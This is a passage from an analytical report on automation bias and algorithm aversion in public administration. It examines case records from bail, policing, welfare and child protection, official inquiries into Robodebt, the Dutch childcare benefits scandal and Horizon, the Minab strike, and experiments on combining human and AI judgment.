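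The mid-Atlantic study is the best evidence of under-trust because it ignores the cut-off and still finds that most judges would have done better with the algorithm's ranking. But it covers only one city, where judges decided quickly and mostly from paperwork. Judges who spend longer with each defendant might make better use of what they learn.

Over-trust is harder to find in court records, which rarely show what a judge would have decided alone. The Wisconsin trial comes closest to showing this. The judge agreed with the PSA more often after seeing it but was no more accurate, so it probably worsened about as many decisions as it improved. The Kentucky and election studies show that judges also follow recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy, which probably produces some over-trust, though neither study measured it.

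The courts therefore probably have problems with both over-trust and under-trust, but the evidence for under-trust is stronger. A general instruction to follow the score more often would still be a mistake. It would probably have reduced misconduct in the mid-Atlantic city, but it would have led judges in Dane County to impose cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

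## What case records show in welfare, employment and policing

Outside the courts, critics of government algorithms often cite two figures as proof that officials trust machines too much. Spanish police kept the risk level assigned by VioGén in about 95% of domestic violence cases, and clerks in Polish job centres changed the category a computer assigned to an unemployed person in just under 1% of cases. Both groups appear to depart from the algorithm less often than American bail judges do.

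### Spanish police and VioGén

The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, worked from public records and interviews because the interior ministry never gave it VioGén's data. The Star reports that officials gave reporters much the same figure in 2024, but they may only have been repeating the old one.

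VioGén has changed since 2014. The developers built the fourth version of its form from cases reported in late 2015. Each risk factor an officer ticked added points, up to a maximum of about 77. A total of 9.4 or less meant "negligible" risk, above 21.9 meant at least "medium", and above 45.3 meant "extreme". The developers chose these cut-offs partly to limit the number of dangerous cases at the bottom and partly to match the number of women at each level to police resources, so the rating an officer accepted reflected staffing as well as predicted risk.

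If the rule against lowering a level already applied in 2014, the 95% includes cases in which an officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it. The developers' book, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, explains that police can tolerate false alarms because most of their measures focus on the woman and need not restrict the rights of the man she has accused, whereas a high rate of missed cases among women at low levels would be unacceptable. But the book also cites research in which heavy intervention was associated with more reoffending in low-risk cases, so raising a level just to be safe may do harm.

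The Star also reports that 55 of 98 women killed after an assessment had a rating of "negligible" or "low", as did about 83% of all active cases in 2024. The remaining 17% of cases account for 44% of the deaths, so the rate of killing was nearly four times as high among them. This comparison is rough, because the deaths come from reports published between 2010 and 2022, while the share of cases is from 2024. It probably understates how well the ratings identified the women at greater risk, since police gave more protection to those with higher ratings.

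AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports how accurately the system predicts repeat violence in general. Given one woman whose abuser attacked her again and one whose abuser didn't, VioGén gives the first woman the higher score about 66% to 80% of the time. The scores are useful, but officers still have many errors to catch.

Some of those errors begin while police are gathering information, before VioGén assigns a risk level. A woman called Luz told reporters that VioGén repeatedly rated her "low" because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. Her level rose to "extreme" after a specialist lawyer helped her. Lobna Hemid was tired during her interview and wanted to go home, and her neighbours say police never questioned them. An officer who asks too little and then accepts the result has made a mistake, but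 distrusting the formula more wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

VioGén's risk ratings can also influence judges, who do not fill in the form. In 2016 a judge cited a "negligible" rating when refusing a restraining order to Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her about a month later. Another judge told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women whom VioGén rates "negligible" or "low". The rate at which police officers accept the ratings does not measure how judges use them.

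Spain's Ministerio del Interior set out a new protocol in January 2025 in *Instrucción 1/2025*. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software in the new system, VioGén 2, can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her. The 95% figure predates these changes, so it doesn't measure how officers use the new version.

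### Polish job centres

Poland began sorting unemployed people by computer in 2014 because its job centres could not afford to help everyone. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of data. Eight of these, including age, gender, disability and time out of work, came from registration, and the rest came from an interview. The interview questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to match each answer to a fixed list, such as a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding a job.

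The program then put the person in one of three profiles. The first was for people likely to find work with little help, and held between 2% and 5% of people. The second held about two thirds and received the most resources. The third held around 30% and was for people with serious difficulties such as addiction or chronic illness, to whom job centres in practice offered little.

The clerk could accept or refuse the result. Early statistics showed that clerks refused it in just under one case in 100. They rarely refused mostly because they lacked time to consider the result in detail, but also because they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. Yet in an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

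It is hard to say how many of the profiles were wrong, because a profile determined what help a person could get, and that help could affect how soon the person found work. But Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used, and the government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

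### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. Each office accepts 95% of the recommendations and overrides the other 50, but officials in Office A are much better at choosing which ones to override.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that correct an error | 45 | 5 |
| Overrides that reverse a right recommendation | 5 | 45 |
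| Accuracy of final decisions | 94% | 86% |
| Share of the tool's errors caught | 45% | 5% |
| Share of right recommendations reversed | 0.6% | 5% |

Office B would do just as well, on average, if it chose its 50 overrides at random. To tell the two offices apart, we need to know what share of the tool's errors officials catch and how many correct recommendations they reverse.

An acceptance rate becomes informative when combined with the tool's error rate, because each override can correct at most one error. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who overrode 1% of them caught at most a tenth of the errors. The clerks let most errors through unless the tool was extremely accurate or they were correcting it in some other way.

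The Spanish figure is more compatible with good judgment. According to the interior ministry, about 8% of women whom VioGén rated "negligible" and 14% of those it rated "low" reported further harm. In 2021 those two levels covered 45% and 42% of active cases, so roughly nine women in a hundred received one of these ratings and then reported harm. By raising the level in five cases in a hundred, officers could have identified at most about half of these women, though many of the attacks may have been unforeseeable.

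### Wrong scores in Pennsylvania

Researchers can rarely tell which recommendations were errors, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let them identify some. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 that a program computed from the family's records. If the program scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the investigation "mandatory", and workers could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. The fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so some families got the wrong score.

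De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones Allegheny workers had seen up to December 2017. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones, so they could tell the two apart, but not very well. Office A catches about the same share of errors but reverses hardly any right recommendations.

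Call workers seem to have done better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. After investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers had useful evidence besides the score, since they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's correct records. They had also learned the job without the tool, and people who join after an agency adopts one may be worse at noticing when it fails.

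In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the program should have computed, but even a correctly computed score could be wrong about the child. The displayed score was the higher of two predictions, one of removal from home and one of another report to the hotline. The county later dropped the prediction of another report because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, as its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Workers who ignored a high score may sometimes have recognized this problem before the county did.

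The recalculated scores may also make the workers look better than they were. Some scores changed because the records changed as a case developed, for example when staff identified a different perpetrator. An investigation can add such facts, so some cases may have a higher recalculated score partly because workers investigated them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault, which is plausible.

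De-Arteaga and colleagues found that before the tool arrived, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of qualifying cases, although the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%. The label doesn't seem to explain this increase, because workers investigated qualifying cases about as often when it wasn't displayed, even when the displayed risk was far too low. Perhaps workers had learned from the tool what a high-risk family looks like, or perhaps the later changes to the records mattered more than the researchers thought.

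### Trials in child protection

Randomised trials compare outcomes for children with and without a score, so researchers don't have to decide which scores were wrong. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, the 21% fall in hospital admissions for injuries amounts to about 34 fewer admissions per 1,000 children. That result falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068), and an earlier version of the paper put the fall at 29%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, and that result was significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

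The teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, which may have been sensible. The score did not include the new allegation, which often matters most in law, and social workers had already investigated many of these children recently. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring an investigation above some score would have produced worse results than letting the teams decide. No team worked under such a rule, so this estimate is less certain than the estimated effect of showing the score.

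Officials followed high scores more closely in a trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report that supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which is encouraging, but foster care is a drastic step, and a fall in reports is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in injuries. Still, both tools seem to have helped, although officials acted on high scores in only one of the two places.

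In another county, the effects of a score shrank over time. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared the two using about 130,000 records. With the score, teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation. They treated high-risk reports much as before. Vaithianathan helped to develop several of these tools, so she had no obvious reason to play down their influence. The result also counts against the fear that officials inevitably defer more as they get used to a system.

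Transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, suggest why a score may have little effect. Teams there discussed a report and reached a view before looking at the score. Eiermann and colleagues studied 207 reports, some of which came with a score, and found that teams changed only two decisions because of it. Staff never questioned a score that matched their view, but they readily found fault with one that didn't. In one case of suspected neglect with a score of 19, a caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school. The team did not investigate. The transcript doesn't show whether the caseworker knew better than the program or was explaining away a warning.

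### Belief in the machine and the cost of disagreeing

Officials rarely say they defer to algorithms. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline staff and found that they most often combined the tool with their own judgment, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. Their use depended on whether they understood the tool, saw value in it and could modify it, on what they thought of human judgment, and on whether the tool matched their expectations. People's accounts of their own deference are not very reliable, though. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning also said that the warning alone was not enough to justify doing so.

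Polish clerks who were critical of the profiling program were still reluctant to overrule it. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why, and found that the reasons lay partly in government policy and partly in how each office worked. Clerks also found ways around the program without openly correcting it. The official override rate therefore understates how much judgment they used, and the other 99% of cases should not be read as agreement.

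An official can have good personal reasons to follow advice that she thinks is wrong. Suppose a call worker is 90% sure that a family with a mandatory label is safe. To close the case, she has to ask her supervisor for approval, a burden we can score as 1. If the child then comes to harm, she will take the blame, a burden we can score as 50. Her expected burden from closing the case is 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 6, while a needless investigation burdens the family and the investigator but hardly affects her. She would still follow the label if she were 99% sure it was wrong, because her expected burden from closing the case would be 1.5.

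Workers in Allegheny County overrode about a third of the mandatory labels, so overriding must have been less burdensome there, or the workers more conscientious. Needing a supervisor's approval doesn't by itself produce near-total acceptance. Time may matter more, since Allegheny's workers could check the family's records, whereas Polish clerks said they were too busy to think the profiles over.

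Spanish officers also have reasons to accept a low risk level that have nothing to do with trusting VioGén. Raising the level creates work for a unit that may already be overwhelmed; a police union says that in some places one officer looks after more than 100 women. If an officer leaves the level alone and the man attacks again, the officer can blame the system. Eticas interprets the 95% figure as a sign that officers treat the level as more than a recommendation and delegate their judgment to it. That may be true of some, but the figure would be the same if officers doubted the level and lacked the time or nerve to change it. Eticas also cites a report that officers relied on VioGén more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. The program had presumably not become more convincing, so they seem to have deferred to it because they lacked time.

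Officials who defer to an algorithm because they trust it should start to override it more when they learn where it fails, even if their workload stays the same. Officials who defer because overriding it takes extra work or risks punishment should override it more when managers give them time, simplify approval and stop punishing reasonable overrides that turn out badly. An office could get a rough idea of which problem it has by asking staff, in confidence, whether they agreed with each recommendation they accepted.

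## Official inquiries into failed government systems

Official inquiries can make officials explain, under oath and with their emails in evidence, why they relied on a computer. Three of the best known concern Robodebt in Australia, childcare benefits in the Netherlands and the Horizon accounting system in British post offices. In each case a public body demanded money from large numbers of people after a computer had flagged them, and many of them owed little or nothing. Many of the officials involved had good reason to know that something was wrong, and others had no power to correct it, so it would be misleading to call all three cases automation bias.

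### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), software compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the department asked the person to go online and explain. If the person didn't reply, or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit the person had received.

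Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, $26,000 in all, and then gives up work to study. She receives a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. The benefit's rules (simplified here) let her earn $300 a fortnight before reducing her payment by 50 cents for each extra dollar. The department spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight, or $700 above the threshold. It calculates that she was overpaid $350 in each of the 13 fortnights and demands $4,550, plus a 10% penalty of $455, although she owes nothing.

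The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a student in almost the same position. Averaging could also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earned nothing in one fortnight and $600 in the next should lose $150 under the same rules, but averaging their income to $300 a fortnight produces no debt. The method works only for people with steady pay, and in 2014 about 53% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

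Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with minimal staff time. Recipients now had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those in the online system.

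According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which tied benefits to actual income in each fortnight. That year the Department of Human Services also compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. The proposal put to cabinet ministers in March 2015 nevertheless left out averaging and promised that the way the department assessed income would not change. In a pilot a few months later, about 60% of people didn't respond, so most debts would probably have to be based on averages.

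Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and with the head of the department in January 2017, without success. The two departments then misled the Ombudsman, who reported that the debts were accurate. When an appeals tribunal rejected debts because an average can't prove what someone earned, the department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. It stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised against the practice. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

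Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*, published before the commission reported, suggests that one reason so many people trusted the system despite all this criticism was a human dislike of uncertainty. That may be true of some staff, but it doesn't fit the commission's findings about the people in charge, several of whom knew that the cabinet proposal was misleading. Someone who conceals how a calculation works is not trusting it blindly. For most debts, there was also no official who considered a recommendation and decided whether to follow it.

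IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. In 2017 the department put a person back into the process by introducing a manual step before the software could average anyone's income, but averaging continued for more than two years. A whistleblower had already complained that officers were "not allowed" to check the automated results against evidence people had sent in earlier, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. If so, even an officer with no automation bias would have had to let wrong debts through.

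Robodebt is also weak evidence against formulas in general. Grove and Meehl defend formulas that have been tested against outcomes. The department tested this one, got a terrible result and used it anyway. It also didn't need to predict people's earnings, because payslips would have shown them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and only two come from its chapter on automated decisions. Most of the rest concern how public servants, lawyers and oversight bodies should behave.

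### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes a risk model that selected suspect applications for childcare allowance and other benefits. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. Tax office staff then examined the selected applications by hand and could ask for more documents. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and in 2020 the data protection authority found that this had made the process discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

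Most of the damage came after the check. Under the "all or nothing" approach, if a family received €12,000 in a year but failed to pay €300 of its own share of the childcare costs, the tax office set the allowance at zero and reclaimed the full €12,000. If it thought the parents had probably acted with malice or gross negligence, it also refused them a personal repayment plan. They then had to repay €500 a month for two years, and could lose their car or home if they failed to. An official who read this family's file carefully and found the missing €300 would therefore have done as much harm as one who simply believed the risk score.

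When a special anti-fraud team suspected a childcare agency, the tax office stopped allowances at once for all parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before anyone had investigated them individually. These stoppages began with officials' suspicion of an agency, so the risk model is not obviously to blame for them.

The warnings go back to 2004, when the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, recommended a clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing, in the parliamentary committee's summary, that the benefits office should "operate like a machine". In 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry called full repayment a very severe penalty for some parents who had not known the rules. The junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, heard about the "all or nothing" approach in late 2014 and asked questions but changed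 nothing. His successor treated a critical 2017 Ombudsman's report as an isolated case until 2019. The courts upheld the approach until October 2019.

The tax office also had a financial reason to be harsh. It received €25 million for extra checks but had to recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits, and checks that cleared families did not help it do so.

Thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, and hundreds of children were taken from their homes as a result, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). The number of victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes a newspaper investigation, based on seven insiders and internal documents, which found that at least 20,000 people who received compensation had not been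 victims.

The committee blamed the cabinet, parliament, the tax office and the courts. It had little chance of finding automation bias, because parliament had excluded the risk profiles and the conduct of lower-ranking officials from its remit. A checker who knew that the model had flagged a file may well have mistaken an innocent gap in it for a sign of fraud. Testing this would require comparing how staff treated similar files with and without a flag.

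### Horizon

Horizon, built by Fujitsu, recorded each post office's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the system showed a shortfall. The Post Office blamed many of these shortfalls on the subpostmasters, who ran the branches under contract, and often treated the shortfalls as theft. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the defective software led to around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions and convictions between 1999 and 2015. The inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result. Compensation schemes had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people by the time of the Post Office's later statement, *We apologise unreservedly*.

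The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) devoted the first volume of its final report to compensation and the human impact, leaving the prosecutions and what executives knew for later. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest and described even that as unlikely. But the first volume contains one important finding on the cause. According to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*, the chairman was satisfied that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors.

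An employee who knew about Horizon's errors and still insisted that the accounts were right was not over-trusting the system. Automation bias is a much closer description of an employee who should have known about the errors but believed the figure on the screen over the subpostmaster's denials. The Horizon case probably involved more automation bias than Robodebt did, since investigators had both the computer's figure and the subpostmaster's contrary account in front of them and accepted the figure.

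They may also have made a mistake about probability. Suppose that in one year, among 10,000 branches, Horizon creates a false shortfall in 20 and the subpostmaster steals from another 20. Horizon's figures are then correct for 99.8% of branches, so a manager could accurately call it very reliable, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false. Anyone who prosecutes on the shortfall alone will accuse an innocent person as often as a thief. These figures are invented, and they leave out honest mistakes in counting cash, which would raise the share of innocent people accused.

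### When the organisation trusts too much

An organisation can trust a machine too much even when hardly any of its staff do, if its procedures assume the output is right. Under Robodebt, a debt stood unless the recipient disproved it, regardless of what individual staff thought of income averaging. The table separates this organisational over-trust from individual over-trust and from other causes.

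| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials believed wrong output | Some may have, but leaders had contrary evidence | Not investigated | Probably some investigators |
| The rule was unsound | Yes, and unlawful | Yes, full repayment for small errors | Yes, where a shortfall alone counted as proof |
| A human check disappeared | Yes | No | No |
| The accused had to disprove the output | Yes | Partly, by supplying documents | In practice, often |
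| Managers had reasons not to look | Promised savings | Checks had to pay for themselves | Earlier prosecutions were at stake |

(The last entry is an inference. Anyone who admitted that Horizon made errors would have cast doubt on convictions the Post Office had already won.)

These causes need different remedies. Training staff to question a computer may help an investigator who sincerely believes in a shortfall that does not exist, but it does not help a Dutch parent who really is €300 short, or a compliance officer whose managers forbid her to look at the payslips.

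### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, speaking anonymously, blamed a series of smaller failures, including outdated intelligence, rushed planning and too much reliance on AI.

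Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Satellite images had shown changes to the targeted site for nearly a decade. If the account is right, this is close to a textbook omission error, because people took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was valid. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software failed. Even if that is true, the staff may have relied too much on Maven by expecting a check that nobody had asked the software to make.

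Conditions in the wider organisation had also made a careful check unlikely. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, drawing on the same Bloomberg report, says that Maven helped staff do hours of work on target lists in minutes. It also says that nobody from the Pentagon's teams for limiting civilian harm, which had suffered cuts, reviewed the site.

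All of this rests on anonymous accounts. In late September 2026 the Pentagon still had not released its report, although officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for months. A UN-backed mission reported that month that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but that finding doesn't settle how much anyone relied on Maven.

### The moral crumple zone

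If the Pentagon eventually blames over-reliance on AI in its report, readers may assume that an analyst should have looked harder. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even with little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the people who designed or managed it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although their instruments had given them misleading information.

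Horizon's subpostmasters are an extreme case. They were the people closest to the software, but they couldn't see how it worked, and some of them went to prison for its errors. An analyst with minutes to approve a target would be in a similar but less extreme position. She might still deserve some blame if she had the old and new images on her screen and didn't compare them, but that depends on how much time someone else had given her.

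Blame can also shift from the person to the machine or the rule. Albright thinks that Kentucky's judges released more defendants once they could blame the legislature's recommendation if something went wrong. Whether an official takes the blame or escapes it probably depends less on the software than on who controls the explanation afterwards. The Post Office controlled the explanation for years. In Australia, the Royal Commission took that control away from the departments and directed its harshest criticism at senior officials and ministers.

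### What inquiries can and can't show

Inquiries can use drafts and emails to trace how a system failed. In Australia, the Robodebt commission used them to establish who had removed the word "averaging" from the proposal for the scheme and what they knew at the time. It also used documents to check officials' excuses. Three officials at the Department of Social Services said they had not known before January 2017 that the scheme used averaging, but the commission found that all three had attended a presentation in March 2016 with slides that disclosed it.

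Witnesses have a reason to say they trusted the system, because admitting that they knew the output was wrong and kept quiet is more damaging. An inquiry that lacks documents to check such statements against may overstate how much officials trusted the system, and therefore how much automation bias there was.

Governments rarely investigate systems that work, which makes it hard to tell the causes of failure from conditions that are merely common. Suppose a country has 1,000 automated systems, and the managers of 900 are under pressure to save money. If that pressure has no effect on whether a system fails, and ten systems fail, inquiries will still find it in about nine of them, and it will look like a cause. Inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal both found such pressure. Documents in both cases link the pressure to particular decisions, which is better evidence than its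 presence alone, but they can't show how many other offices faced the same pressure and kept their checks.

Warnings are also easy to overrate in hindsight. A large department receives many complaints about schemes that turn out fine, and an inquiry looks for those that proved right. Some warnings are serious even without hindsight, however, and the finding that averaging gave a different answer from a manual calculation 95% of the time was alarming in 2014, before anyone knew how the scheme would end. To learn how often offices ignore warnings like that, researchers would have to choose a sample of systems before knowing which had failed.

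## Experiments on combining people and algorithms

Experimenters can give the same cases to people alone, to an algorithm alone and to people who see the algorithm's advice, and compare the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each of 370 results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

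That second comparison sets a hard standard, because the researchers could identify the better party after seeing the results, whereas an office has to choose beforehand. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any one office.

### Who was better to begin with

When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

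| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, exactly one of the two would have been right on about 48 of every 100 hotel reviews. People working with the AI seem to have judged 29 of those 48 correctly, while always following the AI would have got 33 right. On the same assumption, exactly one would have been right on about 36 of every 100 birds. People working with the AI got 31 of those 36 right, compared with 22 for people who ignored it.

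Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That may be true, but people could produce the same pattern without that skill. Suppose they always move 30% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. If a person's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 15, and the errors are unrelated, the final estimate has a typical error of about 8.3, which is lower than either. If the person's typical error is 15 and the AI's is 10, the result is about 10.9, which is lower than the person's but higher than the AI's.

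An office needs to know whether its staff or its algorithm predicts better before it decides how to combine them. Grove and Meehl's studies suggest that staff will seldom be better at predictions about people, though there are exceptions, such as the tenth of bail judges who outperformed their algorithm.

The experiments are now fairly old. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But losses reappear in a much larger update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), for which AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results. Across 420 papers, people with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20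 without the eight most unusual ones. The update excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it is more relevant to a caseworker using a chatbot than to a police officer using VioGén.

### Radiologists and fact-checkers with good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows how professionals can make poor use of good advice. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probability estimate, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

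The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its prediction moved their estimates about 18% closer to it but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. This supports the critics' claim that experts hold useful private information.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, where 1 would be correct, and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake can lead a radiologist to change her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of all patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that is slight evidence that the patient has the condition. But if the AI usually gives 60% for X-rays that look this suspicious to the radiologist,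 30% is lower than expected, and she should lower her estimate.

The AI's figure was misleading in this way in about 23% of readings, and seeing it made those readings worse. It helped a good deal in another 25% and did slight harm in the remaining 52%, so the average effect was near zero. These radiologists trusted the AI too little and were still misled by it, so neither "automation bias" nor "algorithm aversion" describes their behavior very well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in theory that someone who combines the evidence perfectly always adds something to the AI, but if they ignore overlap in that evidence, the AI does better alone once it is good enough.

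Ordinary people made a related mistake when checking facts. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements were true. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, of the probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had simply copied the AI.

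The totals were similar, but the results varied widely with the probability the AI gave. When it gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, well above chance. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to copy it. They gave the AI roughly the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

### What a remedy has to achieve

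A remedy for over-trust can make people reject more wrong advice and still leave them less accurate, because they may also reject more correct advice. Suppose a tool is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, and staff accept 95% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy is 89.5%. If a warning campaign cuts acceptance of wrong advice to 30% but also lowers acceptance of correct advice to 85%, their accuracy drops to 83.5%.

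If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, a remedy improves accuracy only if

(1 − *p*) × (fall in wrong acceptance) > *p* × (fall in right acceptance)

An experiment that reports only how many wrong recommendations people followed can't show that a remedy for over-trust worked, because the remedy may also have led people to reject right ones. If a tool is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy improves only if acceptance of wrong advice falls by more than nine percentage points for each point that acceptance of right advice falls. If the tool is right 70% of the time, the threshold is about 2.3 points. An office that considers one kind of error worse should weight the two accordingly.

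### Accountability and pay

Making people answer for their accuracy, the obvious remedy if they accept advice out of laziness, has had mixed results in experiments. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as one in which accountability improved performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

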